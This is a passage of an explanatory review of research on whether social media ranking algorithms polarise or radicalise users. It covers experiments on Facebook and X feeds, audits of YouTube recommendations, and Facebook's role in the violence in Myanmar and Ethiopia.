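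Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Courthouse News reported that they also published a response alongside the criticism. *Science*, which had published the study, added an editorial. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal's editor told the *Wall Street Journal* that the editorial was added so that readers of the paper would know about the concerns.

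According to University College Dublin, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but says it had no right to approve the paper before publication. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* says the company was closely involved in choosing the research questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, titled his assessment "Independence by permission".

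A newer Meta-backed paper, which found that people rarely saw untrustworthy content, has prompted a similar argument. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) objects that the paper counted anything Meta's detection missed as trustworthy. It cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers flagged. The 2023 study has a similar weakness because it counted posts as untrustworthy only if they came from users with at least two reports against them.

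### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment tested only the effect of leaving a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both leaving one and switching to one. X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

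Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment. Among them, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed where they were. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. The table compares the people who switched with those who stayed, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off |
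|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

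The estimates for switching the ranked feed on are imprecise because they depend on only about 1,200 people. The true effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from less than one percentage point to nearly nine. Testing many outcomes also increases the chance that some will look significant by luck. To guard against this, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the feed on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. This is fairly good evidence that opinions shifted, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

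Switching the ranked feed off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the reported statistics imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the change would have been about −0.12. A lack of data doesn't explain the difference, since the comparison for switching off included three times as many people as the one for switching on.

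### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. X's ranked feed showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, including those of conservative activists, and some users then followed those accounts. When these users later switched to a chronological feed, they still saw posts from those accounts.

Suppose someone follows 50 accounts, 5 of which belong to conservative activists. The ranked feed introduces 5 more activists, and the person follows them, so activists now make up 10 of the 55 accounts. Switching to the chronological feed leaves those 10 in place. An experiment that starts at this point can measure any further effect of the ranked feed, but not the effect it has already had, because the algorithm has influenced both feeds being compared. The experiment would also miss any earlier persuasion, because people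 don't automatically drop an opinion when they stop seeing the posts that led to it.

The data fit this explanation. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those who had switched on the algorithm than among those who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). But the figures on whom people followed cover only 556 of the 1,206 people in this part of the experiment, because the rest didn't provide usable account data. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to follow activists, so they can't be sure that following them caused the change in opinion.

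The two groups may also have responded differently because they were different kinds of people. The ranked feed was X's default, so anyone using the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who choose their own settings may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. Some had probably used the ranked feed before, so the experiment may understate its effect on someone who has never seen it.

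Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) generally considered the study rigorous. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome cautioned that the shift might be a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time, and not evidence of a built-in political bias. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Twitter's ranked feed already favoured right-wing parties in most of the countries studied in 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company, so it is harder to attribute the whole pattern to him.

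The effect seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If so, the feed may have strengthened views that people were already inclined to hold, without changing many opponents' minds.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed only one kind of content. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a volunteer's X feed, sent it to a language model for scoring, and rearranged it before the volunteer saw it.

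The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged any post that expressed at least four of them, which was about a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds.

The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts further down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed 1,256 people after a week of altered feeds:

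- With about 91% fewer flagged posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1).
- With about 23% more flagged posts, people felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8).

The changes also affected how angry and sad people felt while using X, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. The warmth result comes from a survey the day after the experiment, so that effect might have faded quickly too. On the other hand, about three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

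Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts from a ranked feed on X, while Guess and colleagues, in the Meta study, replaced the whole feed and increased the amount of political content. This difference makes the results easier to reconcile than an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested in saying that the X study directly challenges the Meta findings. The X experiment shows that hostile posts can affect feelings, but not that X's normal ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison and found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

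Stray and colleagues used a similar extension for a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings. Some alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, while others added reliable news or political posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it usually grows in two and a half years.

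This result is less secure than the sample size suggests. The last survey received only 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no evidence that people dropped out of some groups more than others. Affective polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes, which increases the risk of a chance finding. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the average effect is close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

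The alternative rankings had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes. A company could therefore reduce hostility without necessarily reducing the time people spend on its platform, but they might enjoy using it less.

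### Putting the experiments side by side

| Experiment | People, including controls | Change | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No significant change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 X users | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | More conservative views on current issues |
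| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 X users | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No significant change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

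The experiments that moved people to a chronological feed consistently provide little evidence that a law requiring platforms to offer one would quickly make existing users less polarised, though such a law might be worthwhile for other reasons. Changing which posts a ranked feed promotes looks more effective, though the measured effects are small.

Changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect than these experiments measured, because it could also change what people post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analysed a debate as a whole and found that a chronological feed consistently reduced the separation between its sides. The structure of the debate could change in this way even if no individual's feelings about the parties did. But this analysis is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment.

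The results also come from systems that have since changed. Facebook reduced the visibility of political and civic news in 2021, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). X has rewritten its ranking system and changed how it treats replies since Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid told Science Media Centre Spain that the results could be different today. The 2023 data can't show whether today's "For You" feed pushes opinions to the right more, less or not at all.

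A better test of switching on a ranked feed would randomly assign people to a feed when they join a platform, before its recommendations have influenced whom they follow. The platform could do this easily, but outside researchers would struggle to recruit enough new users.

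## YouTube recommendations and extremist videos

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube started recommending white supremacist rants to her. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Researchers have tested her claim many times since, and their results have depended on the method and on whether the data came from before or after a change YouTube made in 2019.

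Critics say that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extreme material, which then changes their beliefs. They call this a rabbit hole. Liu, Hu and colleagues distinguish it from a filter bubble, in which the system keeps offering more of what a viewer already likes (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). For example, someone who watches a moderate video about gun rights is in a filter bubble if the next twenty recommended videos are equally moderate, and in a rabbit hole if they get more extreme.

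### Watch time and the 2019 change

YouTube recommends videos on its homepage and in a sidebar next to the video that is playing. If autoplay is on, the top video in the sidebar starts when the current one ends. YouTube says recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching, according to *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022).

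In 2012 YouTube made watch time its main objective. Suppose 10% of viewers would click on a news report and watch it for 4 minutes, while 5% would click on a conspiracy film and watch it for 20. The film would average 1 minute of watch time per showing and the report 0.4 minutes, so the film would rank higher even though half as many viewers would click on it. The accusation that YouTube's recommendations favor extremist videos is plausible if those videos hold attention in this way. By 2019 YouTube's engineers also described "satisfaction objectives", such as likes and ratings, according to *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019).

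In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. The company later reported that watch time from recommendations of these videos had fallen by 50%, and then reported a 70% fall for recommendations from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had checked these figures against independent data on what people watched.

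*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) offers some outside support. It tracked next-video recommendations from more than a thousand popular information channels and found about 40% fewer conspiracy videos among them in early 2020 than when YouTube announced the change. The drop had been larger in spring 2019 but then partly reversed.

### Crawls without a viewing history

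Ledwich and Zaitsev sorted 816 political channels by ideology and scraped the recommendations that YouTube showed to a viewer who wasn't logged in. Most recommendations led towards mainstream channels. Fox News received more than half of the recommendations to partisan right channels, while white identitarian and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. They concluded that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

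McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objected that this holds only for new users with no viewing history. The objection is serious because the accusation concerns how YouTube responds to what someone has already watched. Ledwich and Zaitsev acknowledged the limitation, and had also noticed that recommendations become more specific with each video. A crawl of this kind can also miss recommendations on the homepage. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) found that the homepage shows no recommendations in a fresh browser until the browser has played a video.

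In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues used 72 million comments on 349 channels to study viewers' histories. They compared three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" entertains white supremacist ideas but rejects the label, and the "alt-right" is openly white supremacist.

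Some commenters moved towards more extreme videos. Among people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017 and whom the researchers could still track a year later, about 12% had gone on to comment on alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups.

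Ledwich and Zaitsev replied that few viewers comment and that a comment may be hostile to the video. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 comments and found only five that criticised the video. A bigger problem is that comments don't show how their writers found the video. For example, a podcaster's interview with a white supremacist can lead viewers to the guest's channel without any algorithmic recommendation.

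The researchers therefore also collected over 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, again without a viewing history, and simulated viewers who clicked on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, a simulated viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, the kind autoplay uses, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. No recommendations led directly from the media channels to the alt-right. The study is good evidence that people migrated, but it offers little evidence that next-video recommendations were responsible, at least as they worked after the January change.

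### What real people watched

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, as would be expected if recommendations pulled viewers towards the extremes. Nor were they more common in longer sessions. About 0.05% of users watched mainly far-right political content, and these users were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

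The records also show which page people visited just before a video:

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 11% |
| A site outside YouTube | 41% | 34% |
| Search, channel pages and other | 15% | 16% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues didn't count views from the homepage as recommended, although YouTube's algorithm also chooses the videos shown there. If homepage views are included, recommendations could account for about 44% of far-right views, or somewhat more if people had several tabs open. That share is large, but the share for left-leaning videos, most of them from mainstream outlets, is even higher. The records don't include recommendations that people ignored, and a test within sessions can't detect a drift over months.

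In the second half of 2020, Chen and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and the recommendations shown next to each video. They tracked 290 "extremist" channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which try to legitimise discredited views. A small group of people with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of these channels. Many of them subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Most participants' resentment was measured in a 2018 survey, so the viewing recorded in 2020 can't have caused it.

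Only 3% of people who didn't already subscribe to such channels watched one of their videos because of a recommendation. This is the most direct evidence against the rabbit hole theory, but YouTube has more than 250 million American users. If the rate held for all of them, about 7.5 million people would have watched such a video this way in a few months. But watching one video is hardly radicalisation, and the "alternative" list included Joe Rogan, whose podcast accounted for 22% of the time people spent on those channels.

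For its report *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited more than 37,000 volunteers to install an extension that let them report videos they regretted watching. Of the 3,362 reports, 71% were about videos that YouTube had recommended. If recommendations drive 70% of viewing, one would expect roughly that share even if recommended videos were no worse than others.

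Mozilla also found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for. That comparison is more informative, but people who search usually know what they want, which may explain some of the difference. Many of the videos the volunteers reported had nothing to do with extremism. YouTube replied that borderline content from recommendations made up well under 1% of viewing.

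### Fake accounts with a history

Muhammad Haroon and colleagues tried to address the objection that crawls lack a viewing history by using sock puppet accounts that had one. In an earlier paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), the group had argued that audits without personalisation probably underestimate radicalisation. For their 2023 study, they trained 100,000 accounts on videos of a particular political leaning and had them follow YouTube's recommendations. The audit took place in 2021 and 2022, according to UC Davis' *YouTube Video Recommendations Lead to More Extremist Content for Right-Leaning Users*.

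YouTube recommended videos that matched partisan accounts' politics, but the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed successive recommendations. The share from conspiracy, alt-right and other "problematic" channels did grow, especially for accounts trained on very right-wing videos. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2.5% chance of being problematic, about 40% of viewers would see at least one.

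Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, pointed out that such an audit has no baseline for what the viewer would have watched otherwise. They built one from 125 real viewing histories taken from browsing records, oversampling heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos as the real viewer. One bot then watched the viewer's next 60 videos, while the other three each picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top sidebar video.

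On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had chosen. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. This is compatible with Haroon's results because the baselines differ. If 40% of a person's own choices are far-right and 10% of the recommendations are, following the recommendations would moderate that person's viewing, even though 10% is far more than a new user would see.

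The person's own choices are also an imperfect baseline because years of earlier recommendations may have shaped them. The experiment could therefore make YouTube seem to moderate a taste that it helped to create. And a bot doesn't choose videos as a person would. If one of 20 recommended videos is extreme, a bot that clicks at random will pick it 5% of the time, while a curious viewer may pick it every time and an uninterested one never will.

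In a further experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then videos from a moderate person's viewing history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the new videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Using YouTube's feedback buttons may be less effective than watching different videos. Mozilla's second report, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), found that the "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

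In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) had participants log in to their own accounts, with their real histories, and click on recommendations according to fixed rules for more than 20 steps. The recommendations narrowed to a smaller range of politics and drifted towards moderately conservative videos for everyone, including liberals. That bias is worth investigating, but the study did not find the increasingly extreme recommendations that Tufekci described.

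### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Most of these studies measured exposure, but Liu and colleagues tested the effect on beliefs. They built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four took the same side as the last video, and for others, three did. Across four experiments with 8,883 people, this difference had almost no effect on opinions.

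The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos people watched that matched their views by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But the largest significant effect on opinions was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and which sequence they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions.

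Sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment, but as in the Meta experiment, an effect too small to detect could still build up over years. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons. Their results count against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalises people in large numbers, but provide little evidence about a few vulnerable people who watch for months.

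### The years before 2019

Tufekci wrote about YouTube as it was in 2018, and almost all the studies of its recommendations came later. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that testing the old system would require recreating it, which is impossible. Archived viewing records can show what people watched then, but only YouTube could have a full record of what it recommended to them.

O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2015) found in *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole* that someone who opened an extreme-right video was likely to be recommended more, and could be surrounded by such material within a few clicks. In 2018 a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that YouTube often recommended more extreme videos to viewers who showed a political bias. Caleb Cain, a young American who said YouTube had drawn him into the far right, gave the *New York Times* his viewing history of more than 12,000 videos.

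Later findings are compatible with this account. Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that viewers of extremist channels were mostly subscribers with strong existing resentments, but they acknowledge that the old algorithm might already have radicalised the people most susceptible to it. Someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would look, by 2020, like a person who had sought it out.

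However, O'Callaghan's viewers started with an extreme-right video, so the study shows a filter bubble rather than a path from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Individual stories can't show how common the experience was. Most importantly, the records from 2016 to 2018 show no drift towards the far right within sessions, and the far-right audience shrank slightly after peaking in late 2016.

*Systematic review* covers 23 studies from 2013 to 2021, of which 14 implicated YouTube's recommendations in leading people to problematic content and only two did not. These counts don't settle the question for extremist videos, because just nine of the 23 studies were about extremist or radicalising content. Others covered vaccines, pseudoscience or children's videos. A study can also find harmful recommendations without finding that they get progressively worse.

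The claim that YouTube radicalised ordinary viewers in large numbers is therefore doubtful for the years before 2019 and has little support since. There is much better evidence that its recommendations helped people already interested in extreme videos find more of them. Brendan Nyhan, one of Chen's co-authors, told Reason that YouTube shouldn't "escape scrutiny" just because people seek such videos out, since it gives the channels free hosting and subscriptions.

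### Shorts and other languages

Most of this research covers American politics and ordinary videos on desktop computers. YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos that people swipe through, gives viewers less choice about what comes next. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) followed chains of recommended Shorts using captions generated from still frames. The videos drifted away from the original topic, and YouTube treated politically sensitive topics differently from general ones. Drift alone doesn't show radicalisation, since a chain that moves from an election to cooking has also drifted.

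*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports "structural asymmetries" in news recommendations during France's 2022 presidential campaign. Its automated browsers ran 180 sessions a day for 12 weeks, starting from YouTube's national news section. The browsers had no viewing history, a limitation the study shares with the American crawls.

*Empire Amplifier* (2026) used sock puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz selected as their language. It found what it calls the "prioritization of colonial content" in a country that was part of the Soviet Union until 1991. A recommender system can therefore fail viewers who use a smaller language without showing them anything extreme.

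The highest rates of hateful recommendations come from an Arabic audit, *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), which found that about 15% of the recommendations it collected led to videos expressing hatred of religious groups. The researchers started with searches about religion, so an ordinary Arabic-speaking viewer would probably see far fewer. Still, 15% is six times the highest rate of problematic recommendations that Haroon and colleagues found for any group of accounts in the United States. The studies used different definitions and starting points, but the gap is large enough that reassuring results from American politics may not hold in Arabic.

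## Facebook's feed in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Human rights groups say Facebook's algorithms spread calls to violence before and during the killing of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar in 2017, and again during Ethiopia's civil war from 2020 to 2022. There is good evidence that incitement was common on Facebook in both countries, where most people post in languages other than English, and that the company was slow to remove it. The evidence that ranking spread it further is weaker, and nobody has measured how much ranking contributed to the violence.

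### Myanmar in 2017

Until 2014 most people in Myanmar couldn't afford a SIM card. The price then fell to about $1.50, and millions of people went online for the first time, often on phones that came with Facebook installed. In July 2014 a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist woman. Deadly riots followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. At the time, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin.

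In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign in which they killed thousands of Rohingya and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80% of those living in the area, fled to Bangladesh. On September 1 the head of the army, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that the country "has no Rohingya race". Facebook banned him the following year.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role in Myanmar, where "Facebook is the Internet". The mission itself repeatedly reported a Facebook post that called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the mission. Commenters on the post urged people to kill him. The mission described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective".

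But the mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it called for an independent investigation. Chris Sidoti, one of its members, later said they had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked. The mission's findings are therefore strong evidence about incitement and moderation, but not about ranking.

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and admitted that it hadn't been "doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. The admission was about moderation, and critics objected that the assessment, like the UN report, didn't examine what the algorithms had promoted.

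### Amnesty's documents

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) took up that question. It argued that Facebook had "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya through its feed and recommendations. Much of its evidence came from internal documents, most of them leaked by Frances Haugen in 2021:

| Document | Covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation, 2016 | German political groups | 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through Facebook's recommendation tools |
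| Memo, July 2019 | All of Facebook | An employee's estimate that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech |
| Comment, August 2019 | All of Facebook | An employee's view that recommendations and engagement ranking helped hate speech to flourish |
| Memo, December 2019 | All of Facebook | Experiments in which hate and misinformation fell when the feed stopped predicting what users would pass on |
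| Memo, March 2020 | All of Facebook | An ethical argument that ranking makes Facebook partly responsible for harm from what it shows |
| Memo, November 2020 | Myanmar | Over 70% of views of an inciting video came from recommendations |

The experiments in the December 2019 memo are the best general evidence because they compared Facebook with and without part of its ranking system. The 2016 figure is harder to interpret because it has no baseline. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of people joining gardening groups, Facebook wasn't favouring extremist groups, though it was still helping them grow.

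Only the last document is about Myanmar. In 2020 Facebook staff investigated a video by Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. Facebook had supposedly banned him two years earlier. The staff found that most of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a recommended video when the previous one ends. If none of those viewers would have found the video otherwise, recommendations more than tripled its views, from 30 to 100. Chaining accounted for 53% of the time people in Myanmar spent watching videos on Facebook (another passage gives 40%), so Wirathu's video seems to have depended on it more than most.

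This is direct evidence that Facebook recommended incitement in Myanmar three years after the atrocities. For 2017, when they took place, Amnesty relied mainly on witnesses. An aid worker who lived there remembered that the most hateful comments came first and that angry reactions seemed to count most. Showing hateful comments first fits a system that ranks by engagement. Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes that year, so an angry reaction counted more than a like but no more than any other emoji.

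Activists had noticed something similar after the Mandalay riots, when Facebook gave users stickers with peaceful messages to post under hate speech. According to one activist, the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, and showed the post to more people. This is a plausible account of how engagement ranking works, but nobody has published figures to confirm it.

Facebook's ranking probably increased the reach of anti-Rohingya posts in 2017, since some of them attracted tens of thousands of reactions and shares. Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses also requires showing that this added reach contributed to them. Soldiers carried out much of the violence in an organised campaign, so the posts may have mattered mostly by building public support for it, and that effect is very hard to measure. Meta told Amnesty that it had made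 "significant" investments in Myanmar in response to the events of 2017, but it wouldn't discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 and may have killed as many as 600,000 civilians. Facebook was the country's most popular social media platform. In October 2021, Facebook posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region. The posts included his photo and workplace and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government.

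The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts. On November 3, a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him dead. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that some commenters had complained that the posts would only warn the professor, and had urged others to act quickly.

The comments and the timing make it plausible that the posts led to the killing. But no public evidence shows whether the killers saw the posts, or whether Facebook's ranking brought them to people who wouldn't otherwise have seen them. The argument that Facebook should have removed the posts doesn't depend on either point.

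Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) has stronger evidence about what Facebook knew in Ethiopia than the earlier report had for Myanmar. In an internal document from 2021, staff rated Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and scored the company's capacity to deal with posts inciting it at zero out of three. By then Facebook had also introduced its "meaningful social interactions" formula, which came too late to affect Myanmar in 2017.

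Some of Amnesty's examples are weaker evidence about the effects of ranking. In July 2021, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that users shared more than 8,000 times, but a prime minister can reach a large audience under any ranking, including a chronological feed.

Meta told Amnesty that it disagreed with the report's findings but couldn't comment further because of pending litigation. It had earlier described its risk assessments and its work with local groups. Some of those groups criticised the company, and one member of its "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected organisations a direct way to report dangerous posts, called it "extremely slow". In December 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, a body the company funds to review its content decisions, recommended an independent assessment of Facebook's role in spreading hate and rumours in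 Ethiopia. Meta said it would "assess the feasibility". Amnesty found no sign of an assessment by October 2023.

### Ranking without reading

Facebook's ranking system could work in Burmese or Amharic long before its safety systems could. A ranking model can predict engagement from earlier engagement, such as who liked a post and how quickly people shared it. These signals don't depend on language, so software can promote a post without analyzing its text.

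To train a classifier to detect hate speech, a company usually needs people to label thousands of examples, and it has to update those examples as slang changes. Burmese posed an extra problem because many phones used a font system called Zawgyi, which stores letters under different codes from the international standard, Unicode. A classifier trained only on Unicode text could fail to recognize a threat typed in Zawgyi. In 2018 Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a Burmese post calling for the killing of Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

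Human moderators could have filled some of the gap, but Facebook had too few. Before Ethiopia's 2021 elections, an employee acknowledged that the company lacked "human review capacity" there. Amnesty says Meta could moderate only four of Ethiopia's 85 languages. Those four (Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya) were the first languages of about 75% of the population in the 2007 census, so coverage was better than the count suggests, though covering a language helps little without enough people to review the posts.

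Haugen told Congress that Facebook knew engagement ranking was dangerous without safety systems, but had not introduced those systems in most languages. Facebook's public statistics obscured how much hate speech it missed. In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, the company had found about 94% before anyone reported it. This is compatible with the internal estimate that Facebook acted on only 2% of all hate speech. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 200, it can find 188 of those 200 itself, or 94%, and still miss 9,800.

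### Emergency measures

Facebook can reduce the spread of dangerous posts without removing them, as it did with its temporary "break-glass" measures around the 2020 US election.

One approach is to demote more posts. Suppose Facebook normally lowers a post's score if a classifier gives it at least a 90% chance of being hate speech. In an emergency, Facebook could lower the threshold to 60%. This would demote more incitement, but also more innocent posts, such as news reports that quote a threat. This approach also requires a classifier that works in the local language.

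Facebook can also limit how often people reshare a post, stop recommending groups, or stop using predictions of what users will reshare, as in the experiments described in the December 2019 memo. Haugen favoured this kind of change because it would protect people in countries where moderation is weakest. It would also slow harmless posts, including urgent warnings about violence.

Facebook did use some of these powers in Myanmar after the atrocities. In 2019 it announced it was reducing the reach of everything posted there by people who repeatedly broke its rules. After the army seized power in February 2021, Facebook reduced the reach of the army's posts, then banned the army. A month after the ban, Global Witness found that Facebook was still recommending pages with pro-army posts that broke its rules.

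For Ethiopia, the main evidence is the 2020 memo in which staff recorded that Zuckerberg wouldn't accept a material loss of "meaningful social interactions". The memo concerned "soft actions", the company's term for measures that stop short of removing a post, and listed Ethiopia among the places where Facebook would try them temporarily. It shows that the company could reduce amplification in a particular country and that it weighed the benefits against lost engagement. The memo dates from about seven months before the war, so it doesn't show what Facebook did during the fighting.

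### Ranking or availability

The hardest question is how much of this material people would have seen on Facebook even without the ranked feed. Answering it would require comparing similar people with and without that feed, as the US experiments did, but no such experiment from the conflicts in Myanmar or Ethiopia is public.

A chronological feed wouldn't necessarily have been safer. It would still have shown people posts from army pages they followed, and it gives more space to accounts that post often, as propagandists do. Some of the incitement also spread outside the feed. In September 2017, people in Myanmar forwarded chain messages on Facebook's Messenger service, where feed ranking didn't determine who received them. One message warned Buddhists of an attack by Muslims, and another warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Mobs then reportedly attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque.

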